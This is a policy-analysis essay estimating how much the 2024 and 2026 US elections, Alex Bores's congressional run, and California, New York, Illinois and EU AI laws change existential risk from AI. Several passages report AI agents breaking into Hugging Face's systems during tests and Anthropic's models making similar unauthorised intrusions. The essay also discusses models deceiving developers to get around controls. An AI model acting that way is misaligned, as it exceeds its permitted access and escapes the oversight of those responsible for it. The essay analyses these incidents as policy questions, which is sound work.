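Forecasts made before the vote were most accurate about promises that a president could keep alone and immediately. The volunteers expected Trump to repeal Biden's order, and he did so on his first day. They also expected Elon Musk, who had warned about AI risk, to fall out of favour with Trump eventually. By the spring of 2025, Musk was preparing to leave the government's cost-cutting programme, and Vivek Ramaswamy, another ally of the technology industry, had already left. Hammond correctly expected the administration to focus on competing with China, though it later approved large chip sales there.

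People had more trouble predicting policy when a candidate's record was mixed. After Trump chose Vance as his running mate, the AI Safety Newsletter noted that Vance had accused large technology companies of exaggerating AI risks to obtain rules that would hurt their competitors. But he had also praised Lina Khan, the regulator best known for challenging those companies. His record was consistent with either a hands-off government or one willing to confront the leading developers, and in 2026 the administration was partly both.

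*Three Months In* checked Hammond's arguments and two other cases for Trump in the spring of 2025. It concluded that all three had given too much weight to the Republican Party's past behaviour and too little to Trump himself. Hammond said at the time that it was "too soon to tell", although he admitted that results so far had mostly been at the bad end of what he had expected. The decisions most relevant to loss of control came more than a year later, in response to models that didn't exist when these forecasts were written.

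A forecaster can allow for this by shrinking the difference she infers from the candidates' records. If she expects only half of a 5-point gap to last until the dangerous period, she should use 2.5 points. With a 25% chance of AGI, the effect of the election falls from 1.25 points to about 0.6. How much to shrink the difference is a guess, but she should shrink it more when the danger is further away. She should also give extra weight to evidence of how a candidate reacts to bad news, such as their handling of an earlier crisis.

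### What would count as evidence

If the world reaches 2032 without an AI catastrophe, that will be almost no evidence about the 5-point gap. The volunteers gave that outcome a 91.25% chance under Trump, and someone who put the risk at 0.1% would have given it 99.9%, so survival would shift the odds towards the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.1. It would also be evidence only about the risk under Trump, because nobody will see what would have happened under Harris. To tell a 30% risk from a 35% risk by the standards of an ordinary medical trial, researchers would need to observe about 1,400 histories under each president in which AGI arrived. A catastrophe would be no better evidence about the gap, since the volunteers thought one was quite possible under either candidate.

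Evidence about the separate steps is easier to find. Papers from Harris's campaign might show whether her advisers planned binding rules for frontier developers. If they planned only to continue Biden's order, the difference between the candidates would look smaller. Records of the discussions in May 2026 could show whether Trump himself insisted on changing the draft or whether any president would have met the same resistance from industry.

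Researchers could also check whether developers told the government as much about their safety tests after Biden's order was repealed in January 2025 as they had before. If they did, the repeal probably had little effect. If some stopped sharing this information, and officials later discovered a danger that those tests had revealed, the repeal would look much more important. Investigators could ask whether the repeal made a difference in each serious incident. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while a test was still running, so a duty to share test results might not have prevented it.

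The accord will test the voluntary approach. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised to create internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. If they keep these promises and developers fix the faults that auditors find, binding rules under Harris might have added less than her supporters expected. If the companies ignore the auditors and face no consequences, there will be a stronger case that the candidates differed greatly, provided there is also evidence that Harris would have required the audits by law.

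The next change of president, in January 2029, may also show how much the election mattered. If a Democrat takes office and keeps Trump's arrangements, that would suggest that circumstances had pushed both parties towards similar policies. If the new president replaces them with mandatory testing, that would show that the choice of president can still matter, though politicians may also have new reasons to fear the AI models of 2029.

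## How much can one seat in Congress, or a midterm election, matter?

A member of Congress has far less power than a president, but a donor is much more likely to affect who wins a House race than who wins the presidency. Eric Neyman, who has written about political donations for several years, weighed these two facts in an estimate he published on 20 October 2025, the day Alex Bores announced that he was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores, a Democratic state legislator, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the largest AI models to follow safety plans and report incidents. Neyman estimated that electing him would lower existential risk by 1 in 5,000, or 2 basis points.

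### From a seat to a risk

| Factor | Neyman's figure |
|---|---:|
| Difference in existential risk between generally wise and generally unwise US government decisions on AI | 5 percentage points |
| Congress's share of those decisions, weighted by importance | 10% |
| How much better Congress would be on AI with Bores in it | 2% |
| Multiplier for other routes, such as a cabinet post | 2 |

The estimate is the product of the four: 5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%.

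Neyman's assumption that the quality of American decisions could change the risk by 5 percentage points depends heavily on how likely he thinks AI takeover is. He gives it a 25% chance, so 5 points is about a fifth of the total risk. If the chance were 0.1%, the same proportion would mean that electing Bores reduced the risk by only 0.008 basis points.

The 10% share given to Congress looks high, because in 2025 and 2026 the president and his officials made nearly all the major federal decisions on AI, including the chip licences and the letter that took two Anthropic models offline. But only Congress can write lasting duties into law, so someone who expects the dangerous period in the 2030s should give it a higher share than someone who expects it before 2029.

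Neyman's 2% implies that 50 members like Bores would move Congress all the way from deciding unwisely about AI to deciding wisely. An equal share for each of the 535 voting members would be about 0.2%, so Neyman is crediting Bores with about ten times the influence of an average member. He thought Bores might be the only member to put AI safety first and to know the subject well. Such a member might get $1 billion for AI safety into a $7 trillion budget, improve other people's AI bills, or sponsor a major law if the public became frightened or a new president was willing to sign one.

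Specialists sometimes have that much influence on a subject few colleagues understand. In New York, Bores persuaded the legislature's leaders to hold a vote on his bill despite heavy lobbying by technology companies. But first-term members of the House rarely decide what comes to a vote. Bores would also have added less as a specialist because voters elected two other people who had written state AI laws in November 2026, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. The alternative to Bores was another Democrat, because the Democratic primary winner in his district almost always wins the seat. That Democrat would probably vote as Bores would on most AI bills, so most of the 2% has to come from what Bores would do besides voting.

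Neyman doubled the result because he thought a House seat might lead to higher office. He gave Bores, if elected, a 4% chance of eventually becoming a senator, 4% of a cabinet-level job, 2% of a governorship and 0.2% of the presidency. If the extra basis point came entirely from the chance of a cabinet job, holding that job would have to lower the risk by 1 / 0.04 = 25 basis points. That is about 6% of the 450 basis points that Neyman's figures leave to the rest of the government. It is a lot for one official, but perhaps not absurd for a commerce secretary, whose department oversees both chip exports and the American testing institute. Bores would have been very unlikely to join a cabinet before January 2029, so the doubling isn't justified for anyone who expects the dangerous period before then.

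If any one of the first three factors is ten times too high, the estimate falls to 0.2 basis points, or 1 in 50,000. If one of these guesses is badly wrong, it is probably too high, because it is hard to imagine any of them being ten times larger. Ten times the first would be 50 percentage points, twice the chance Neyman gives to an AI takeover. Ten times the second would leave the president with no influence, and ten times the third would mean that five members like Bores could transform Congress.

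One reader also doubted whether electing Bores would do more good than harm. Bores had said that being pro-safety was being pro-innovation, and had praised New York's funding of a new AI research centre. The reader thought humanity's best hope was a ban on frontier development, which an ordinary Democrat might accept if opinion shifted but a committed supporter of innovation might resist. If there were an illustrative 25% chance that Bores would make Congress 2% worse instead of 2% better, the expected benefit would halve to 1 basis point.

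### The price of a seat

Neyman put Bores's chance of winning at 20% and then asked how far money could raise it. Extra votes matter only in a close race. As a first approximation, he supposed that the winner's margin was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 30 points, that Bores had a two in three chance of finishing in the top two, and that in a close finish he was as likely to be behind as ahead. The chance of losing by less than one point is then

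1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/90, or 1.1%.

A more elaborate model gave a 1.45% chance that Bores would lose by less than one percentage point. About 90,000 people usually vote in this primary, so 1,000 votes is slightly more than one point, and Neyman settled on a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes.

He guessed that $300 of advertising would gain one vote, so $300,000 would gain 1,000 votes and have a 1.6% chance of changing the result. That is about $190,000 for each percentage point added to Bores's chance of winning. He divided this by 2.5 for money given on the first day, because a strong opening total attracts endorsements and discourages rivals. He then added about a tenth for the opposing money that Bores's fundraising might provoke, which gave $85,000 per percentage point. His figure for donations later in 2025 was $105,000.

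At $85,000 per point, the cost of lowering existential risk is

$85,000 × 100 / 2 = $4.25 million per basis point.

Neyman's $8.5 million figure describes the first donations. Later ones buy less, so Neyman was not claiming that $8.5 million would guarantee victory. Even so, the estimate compares well with the Harris campaign. For that campaign, the volunteers' figures for AI risk before 2032 imply a cost of about $50 million per basis point, nearly 12 times the cost in Neyman's estimate. A commenter on that estimate recalled that another writer had treated $100 million per basis point as the threshold for a good bet.

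| Case | Reduction in risk if Bores wins | Cost per basis point |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neyman's figures | 2 basis points | $4.25 million |
| No credit for later offices | 1 basis point | $8.5 million |
| One factor ten times too high | 0.2 basis points | $42.5 million |
| Two factors ten times too high | 0.02 basis points | $425 million |

By the commenter's standard, the donation survives one tenfold error but not two.

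Michael Dickens rebuilt the election half of the calculation using ranges instead of single numbers. His 50% interval for the price of a percentage point ran from $36,000 to $380,000, compared with Neyman's $40,000 to $170,000. He agreed with the structure of the model, and his interval was wider mainly because he was less sure what a vote costs. He found one study that implied $145 a vote in the 1990s, and a campaign mail experiment that implied an implausibly low price. He called two other inputs, the bonus for early money and the discount for opposing money, "completely made up", and suspected that the discount was too small.

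He also pointed out that the model stops at the election result. To estimate the cost of preventing extinction, someone would have to work out how a representative changes which AI laws pass and how those laws change the risk. Dickens left that for later, while Neyman had estimated it with four guesses. On Dickens's interval, with the 2 basis points held fixed, the cost ranges from $1.8 million to $19 million per basis point. A tenfold error in estimating how the election result changes the risk would matter about as much as that whole range, so most of the uncertainty lies there rather than in the election estimates that both men examined closely.

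Donating also carried a career risk that these prices don't include. Political donations are public, and Neyman thought the Trump administration might reject job applicants who had given to Democrats. He estimated a 10% chance that donating would keep a technical researcher from getting a government job she wanted. He therefore advised her not to donate if the chance that she would want such a job, multiplied by her value in it as a fraction of Bores's value in Congress, exceeded 2%. For policy researchers, who he thought would face closer scrutiny, the limit was 1%.

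### What the primary tested

Bores lost on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, a former aide to the retiring congressman and to Michael Bloomberg. Campbell and Wuthmann (2026), in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*, report that outside groups spent more than $39 million on the race. At the usual turnout, that is over $430 per voter. Bloomberg supplied $10 million to support Lasher, and more than $20 million came from committees funded by AI executives.

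Most of the AI money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Public First, a network that favours stricter AI rules, spent $15 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future, which favours light rules, spent $8 million opposing him, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Neyman had expected about $2 million if an industry super PAC entered the race.

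His 10% discount had two parts. He thought the super PAC would probably attack Bores whatever he raised, but might spend $300,000 more for each extra $1 million in early donations. He also allowed a 5% chance that the extra $1 million would bring in a group that would otherwise have stayed out. Since he considered super PAC money a quarter as effective as early donations, the loss per $1 million was

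0.80 × $300,000 / 4 + 0.05 × $2 million / 4 = $85,000,

or 8.5%, which he rounded up. If both responses were four times as large, in line with the $8 million, the discount would be 34% and the price of a percentage point on the first day would rise from about $85,000 to about $115,000.

That correction is modest and may be in the wrong direction. The discount depends on how much extra opposition each extra donation provokes, which the total does not show. Leading the Future named Bores its main target in November 2025, and might have done so no matter how little he had raised. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, written two months before the vote, Neyman argued that the attacks had helped Bores by bringing him national news coverage. He had raised his estimate of Bores's chances to 30%, about the same as prediction markets. The attacks may also have attracted some of the $15 million spent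 on Bores's side.

The influx of money undermined the estimate mainly by making each donation less useful. By April, Neyman thought $3,500 would gain about five votes instead of 12, and would raise the chance of victory by a little over 0.01 percentage points. That implies a cost of nearly $350,000 per point, four times the original figure. He had expected part of the increase, because donations no longer had the advantage of being early. At the October price, Public First's $15 million would have bought 176 percentage points, which is impossible, so the cost per point of the first donations is a poor guide to the cost of later ones.

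The result is weak evidence about any of this. Neyman had always thought Bores more likely to lose than to win, and the loss favors his 80% forecast of a loss over an even-odds forecast by a factor of only 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The margin is more informative, since the case for donating rested on the chance of a very close race. The Associated Press called the race just after 10 p.m., about an hour after the polls closed, so the gap was probably not a few hundred votes. But if a model gives a narrow loss a 1.6% chance, the absence of one is little evidence against the model. Neither the result nor the margin tests the estimate of 2 basis points, and a victory would not have tested it either.

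Neyman's second choice for donations in October 2025 was Scott Wiener's campaign. He rated a gift to it about 75% as good as one to Bores, mainly because Nancy Pelosi had not yet said whether she would give up the seat. She retired and Wiener won it, but his win doesn't show whether the donations made the difference.

### The midterms and the AI money

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026). KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026) reports a final Senate result of 56 to 44 and a Democratic gain of 42 House seats by mid-November. A week after the vote, HeadTopics' *Democrats Secure Senate Majority as Alaska and Mississippi Votes Continue* projected that Democrats would hold 255 of the 435 House seats.

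| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter AI rules | Light federal rules |
| Backers include | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Reported spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41 |

The spending figures and race results come from NDTV Profit, which listed two of Leading the Future's races as undecided. The group's candidate has since lost one of them, in Mississippi. Scripps News (2026) found in election filings that Leading the Future had raised $125 million, while Public First Action, which is part of the rival network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

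Leading the Future won at least 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but these rates reveal more about which candidates the groups chose than about what their money achieved. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that both networks largely stayed out of contested general elections, and that Leading the Future's candidates in November mostly had safe seats. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without help and the other eight had an even chance. The expected number of winners is

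40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42,

even if the money had no effect at all. Public First's record is no more informative. If its 17 candidates had each had an even chance, 8.5 would have won on average, with a standard deviation of about 2, so ten winners would be unremarkable.

A group can have good reasons to support someone who is going to win anyway. Grateful members of Congress may listen to it, and it needs only a few allies to weaken a bill. But candidates do not always side with the groups that support them. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main beneficiaries of Leading the Future's money, wants federal guardrails on AI. Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, declared his support for state AI rules after the group had spent over $2 million on advertisements for him.

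Its allies took a bigger risk in South Carolina, where they spent more than $4 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points. Groups often send money to candidates who are already in trouble, so her defeat does not show that the money was useless.

The AI networks did not decide who controls Congress. Together they spent about $117 million, while Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, much of it on Republicans in Texas who lost. Voters seem to have been angry mainly about high costs. No single seat decided control either. Democrats needed 51 seats to run the Senate, because the Republican vice president breaks ties, and they won 56. The 56th seat still has some value, since it leaves Democrats with one fewer Republican to persuade, but the 51st would have mattered far more in a closer year.

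### What the new Congress can do

From 3 January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees, decide what comes to a vote and be able to subpoena documents and testimony. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for many bills on AI systems and data centres. Few are likely to become law while Trump is president. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) lists four obstacles: the veto, the Senate's 60-vote rule, disagreements among Democrats and the approaching 2028 election.

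Most bills need 60 senators to end debate, so a united Democratic party would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, that would be 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 35 in the House. The veto therefore prevents the new majority from imposing licences or compulsory tests on frontier developers by itself, but a bill that many Republicans also want could still pass. National Law Review gives children's online safety and controls on chip exports the best odds.

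Congress has more freedom to investigate, because neither hearings nor subpoenas need the president's signature. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. At present a company can ignore the request. After January a committee could demand its internal records of an incident and question its managers under oath, though the company could go to court to delay this. Officials could learn about dangers that developers would prefer to keep quiet, but mostly after an incident had happened. A committee also has to know roughly what to ask for, and it cannot order anyone to delay a model.

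AI safety will compete with other subjects for committees' limited time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' plans, which also cover surveillance, social media and Musk's companies. On 23 November the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, promised a wide-ranging investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. If the investigation leads to stricter enforcement of chip controls, it might affect AI risk more than a hearing about a particular model.

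Spending bills also give Congress some power over the president, because he needs them to keep the government running. Both parties want to pass the annual defence bill too. Members can attach AI provisions to these bills, and Trump would have to accept the provisions or reject the whole bill. Even small sums could matter. Neyman guessed that electing Bores would bring in an extra $50 million a year, on average, for AI safety research, which is five times the first annual budget of the American testing institute.

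Congress can block things more easily than it can pass laws. The Senate can refuse to confirm the president's nominees, and either chamber can stop preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter. Democrats already had 47 senators before the election, enough to block an ordinary preemption bill under the 60-vote rule, so the election helped them most against preemption clauses attached to bills that have to pass.

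Neyman's figures can be used for a rough estimate of the midterms' effect. On those figures, the whole difference between a wise and an unwise Congress is 10% of 5 points, or 50 basis points. Suppose a forecaster thinks the change of majority moves Congress a fifth of the way towards wise decisions on AI, but that only a quarter of the benefit can get past this president. The reduction in risk is

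50 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 2.5 basis points.

These fractions are illustrative. A forecaster who expects the new majority's policies to hamper careful developers and help careless ones abroad would make the result negative.

The comparison also casts doubt on the estimate for Bores. Without the doubling for later offices, Neyman put his effect at 1 basis point, or 40% of the effect of a change of control in both chambers. If the president would have blocked three quarters of Bores's work too, his effect during this term falls to 0.25 basis points. The original figure holds only if most of his influence would have come after January 2029 and the dangerous period would not have come before then.

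### Whether such races frighten other legislators

Neyman came to think that the Bores race also mattered because Leading the Future cared more about making an example of Bores than about keeping him out of Congress. He thought Bores was likely to lose anyway, so the group could take credit for the defeat, and other politicians would avoid supporting AI safety rules for fear of being targeted too. In his account, the group was copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had opposed Katie Porter's 2024 Senate campaign in California. Neyman's acquaintances in Washington told him that the strategy was working and that advisers were warning members of Congress to avoid the subject.

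Even a weak effect of this kind could matter. If the race made 50 members a tenth less willing to support good AI policy, and each has an equal 0.2% share of Congress's influence, the loss would be 50 × 0.2% × 0.1 = 1%, half the 2% improvement Neyman expected from Bores himself. An upset victory might have emboldened the same members by a similar amount. Neyman noted that politicians would draw opposite lessons from a one-point win and a one-point loss, even though the two results would be almost the same evidence about the super PAC's power.

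The evidence for deterrence is thin, however, and consists mainly of private conversations reported by a supporter of Bores. The study of close House races by Lee, Moretti and Butler found no sign that politicians in a weak position moderated their votes, which counts somewhat against the theory. But the study looked at prominent votes on which most members had long-settled views. A member with no record on AI can avoid the subject with little political risk, and nobody would notice if she decided not to sponsor a bill.

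After June, the attack also seems to have hurt the attackers. Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. By November, Bores was calling an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign". According to the report carried by NDTV Profit, Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expected members to fear voters more than the industry's money. Bores and Jacquez both want stricter rules, so they had reason to encourage these views.

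The Democrats' plans for new AI bills suggest that any fear the race caused was limited or did not last. They don't show that the race had no effect, because legislators have had new reasons to act since then, including AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks after the primary and later incidents. Some members may also support a bill in public while privately helping to weaken it. In *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, McQue (2026) expects stiff opposition from the administration, so a nervous Democrat can vote for a strict bill in 2027 knowing that it will probably never become law.

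To test whether the industry's money deterred members of Congress, researchers could follow them over the next two years. It may have done so if members who face serious primary challenges sponsor fewer AI safety bills than similar colleagues in secure seats, and the gap is wider than it was before 2026. Researchers could also look at the three weeks between Bores's defeat on 23 June and the disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on 16 July, but Congress does too little in that time for the comparison to mean much.

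## How much depends on whether a particular AI law passes?

Federal policy on frontier AI is mostly voluntary, so the binding American rules come from the states. California offers the best chance to see how much one law matters. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill on 29 September 2024 and signed a milder one exactly a year later. Scott Wiener, then a state senator, wrote both bills.

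### The bill that Newsom vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a detailed safety plan and be able to shut down every copy under its control. The developer could not have released the model, or used it internally for anything except training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

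From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each year whether the developer was complying. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million.

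In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have considered whether a system was used in a risky setting. Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of powerful companies, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

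A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He had objected to singling out the largest models, but SB 53 does that too, so he probably cared more about how heavy the duties were.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026.

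| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Developer chooses the content, publishes it and must follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release or internal use at unreasonable risk | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it promptly | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some autonomous behaviour | Within 15 days, mostly after death, injury or huge damage |
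| Risks from internal use | Covered by the ban | Summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Largest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Some of the weakening happened while legislators were working on SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes that the bill's supporters accepted to reduce opposition. The changes cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. They also removed an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, a date chosen to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

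The most useful duty left in SB 53 may be the requirement that companies follow their published safety plans. Before 2026, a company that broke its own plan risked only embarrassment, and now it risks a fine. But the company writes the plan and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The fine is also small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that has to pay it.

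### What the veto cost

The veto delayed by about a year the duties that both bills share, such as published safety plans and whistleblower protection, and it removed the stricter duties altogether.

The delay would have mattered most if AI had become dangerous in 2025. Since no catastrophe happened that year, the remaining harm is that officials and companies have one year less experience with the rules.

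Some of the lost provisions could have done more than others to prevent loss of control. The shutdown rule would have added little, because developers can already switch off models on their own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The ban on unreasonable risk could have done more, since it covered internal use and a developer might lose control of a model before releasing it. But officials would often have learned of a danger too late to go to court, because a developer had up to 30 days after first using or releasing a model to send the state its assessment. The ban would have worked mainly by making managers afraid of being sued.

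Suppose a forecaster in September 2024 put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and thought 2% of that risk fell in 2025. If the shared duties remove 1% of the risk while they are in force, a year's delay costs

10% × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.002%, or 0.2 basis points.

For the lost provisions, suppose there is a 50% chance that they would still have been in force in the dangerous period, an 80% chance that they would have covered the developer in question, a 3% chance that they would have made it stop in time, and a 50% chance that no other developer would soon have made the same mistake. The cost is

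10% × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.06%, or 6 basis points.

All these inputs are illustrative, and the 3% is the hardest to defend. Even if it were ten times too high, losing the provisions would still matter three times as much as the delay. News reports that treat SB 53 as a late replacement for SB 1047 can therefore mislead readers about what the veto did.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She said the original version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

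New York's amended RAISE Act requires the same safety plans and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the system. Large developers must pay for that office and may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement naming their owners and a contact for officials. The office can also write rules, which could matter more than anything now in the act because a regulator can respond to a new danger faster than a legislature.

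Illinois revived the requirement for outside audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, a date given by Digital Policy Alert. Incident reporting begins on 1 January 2027, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly audits from January 2028, two years later than SB 1047 would have. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit requirement as the first in any state.

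Under the Illinois law, an auditor will check whether a company has published and followed its own plan, but not whether the model is safe, so a company with a weak plan could pass. The law may also duplicate the outside audits that the leading developers promised in the White House accord, so it will matter most if they break that promise.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of these state laws. It has imposed duties on companies that supply general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies that supply the most capable models, normally those trained using more than 10^25 operations (a tenth of California's threshold), must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it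 from the European market.

The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. A fine that large could change a decision about a product, whereas California's fines probably couldn't. But by late 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only a few months, which is too short to judge how firmly it will use them. It also can't stop an American company from training a model in the United States and using it there.

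### Would these laws have caught the incidents of 2026?

The break-in at Hugging Face and the similar intrusions by Anthropic's models happened during tests and involved models acting without permission, so they are good cases for checking whether laws meant to reduce loss of control would work.

| Law | Status in July 2026 | Must the developer report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|
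| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Probably, within 72 hours |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Probably only if the agents also deceived the developer |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Starts January 2027 | As in California |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Starts January 2027 | As in California |
| EU AI Act | Duties in force, fines from August | Possibly, depending on the harm and whether the act covers the model |

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require death, injury, or harm on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and no one has reported such harm from these break-ins. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour. An agent that hacks a stranger's server without hiding anything from its developer doesn't fit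 the fourth kind.

SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly. A developer would have had to report a model that acted on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's original version of the RAISE Act had a similar clause about autonomous behaviour, but the amended act uses California's definition. Newsom's veto and Hochul's amendments therefore kept out of law the wording that best fits what happened in 2026.

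Even the broader wording would have led only to a report. That report would probably have been late, because the 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred, and both companies learned of their models' intrusions late.

Other duties in SB 53 did apply to OpenAI and Anthropic. They had to publish how they manage the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to follow what they published. If either company had promised to isolate dangerous tests and failed to do so, the attorney general could seek a fine. The companies also had to send the state a summary of each assessment of these risks. None of these duties required them to get approval before running a test.

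SB 1047 had a slightly better chance of preventing the break-ins. It would have placed a general duty of care on developers from before training began and required yearly audits starting in 2026. An auditor who examined how a company isolates its tests might have found that some tests could reach the internet. The chance is hard to estimate but is surely well below one half, since Anthropic and its specialist partner had both misunderstood their own setup. The bill's ban on unreasonable risk would not have helped, because it exempted reasonable evaluation, and both companies were evaluating their models.

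### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Congress can override all the state laws at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision from the bill.

That count makes senators look more united than they were. Supporters had been negotiating a five-year version of the ban, but the deal collapsed the night before the vote, and Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban, then voted with the others to remove it. If the deal had held, the vote might have been close. California, New York and Illinois passed their laws later, and a ban would have made those laws unenforceable or forced the states to risk federal broadband money to keep them. The deal's collapse may therefore have mattered more than the signing of any one state law.

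Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December, President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. The order also threatened some states' federal funding. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the order's effect depends on how judges rule and how much states need the money. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act days later, as National Law Review notes, and Illinois passed its own law the next summer.

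Some bills in Congress would add federal requirements instead. One, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them. Neither that bill nor the AI Kill Switch Act had become law by the November elections. Those elections made a federal ban on state rules harder to pass.

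The effect of a federal law depends on whether it sets a floor (a minimum that states may exceed) or a ceiling (a limit on what states may require). In the next table, where all figures are illustrative, the three state laws together lower the risk by 15 basis points, 3 of which come from the Illinois audits. Weak federal duties would lower it by 5 points on their own, but they only repeat what the states already require. Strong federal duties would lower it by 20 points on their own, 5 of which overlap with the state laws.

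| Federal law | Total reduction in risk | Change |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 15 | 0 |
| Ceiling with no duties | 0 | −15 |
| Ceiling with weak duties | 5 | −10 |
| Floor with weak duties | 15 | 0 |
| Ceiling with strong duties | 20 | +5 |
| Floor with strong duties | 30 | +15 |

An empty ceiling would do five times as much harm as the Illinois audits would do good, so a campaigner who made such a ceiling one percentage point less likely would reduce the risk as much as one who made the audits five points more likely. The table also shows why someone worried about AI risk might accept a ceiling. If Congress offered strong duties only in exchange for overriding the states, refusing the deal would leave the risk 5 basis points higher than accepting it. She would have more reason to refuse if she expected the federal government to stop enforcing the duties, since no state could then step in.

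State legislators have prepared for federal minimum standards. California can let developers satisfy its incident-reporting rules by following equivalent or stricter federal ones. Illinois extends this approach to its rules on risk reduction and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

State laws can also affect what Congress does. Developers say they can't follow dozens of conflicting laws, and MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that matching laws in California and New York could better withstand federal challenges. The laws don't match exactly, since a developer has 15 days to report an incident in California but 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

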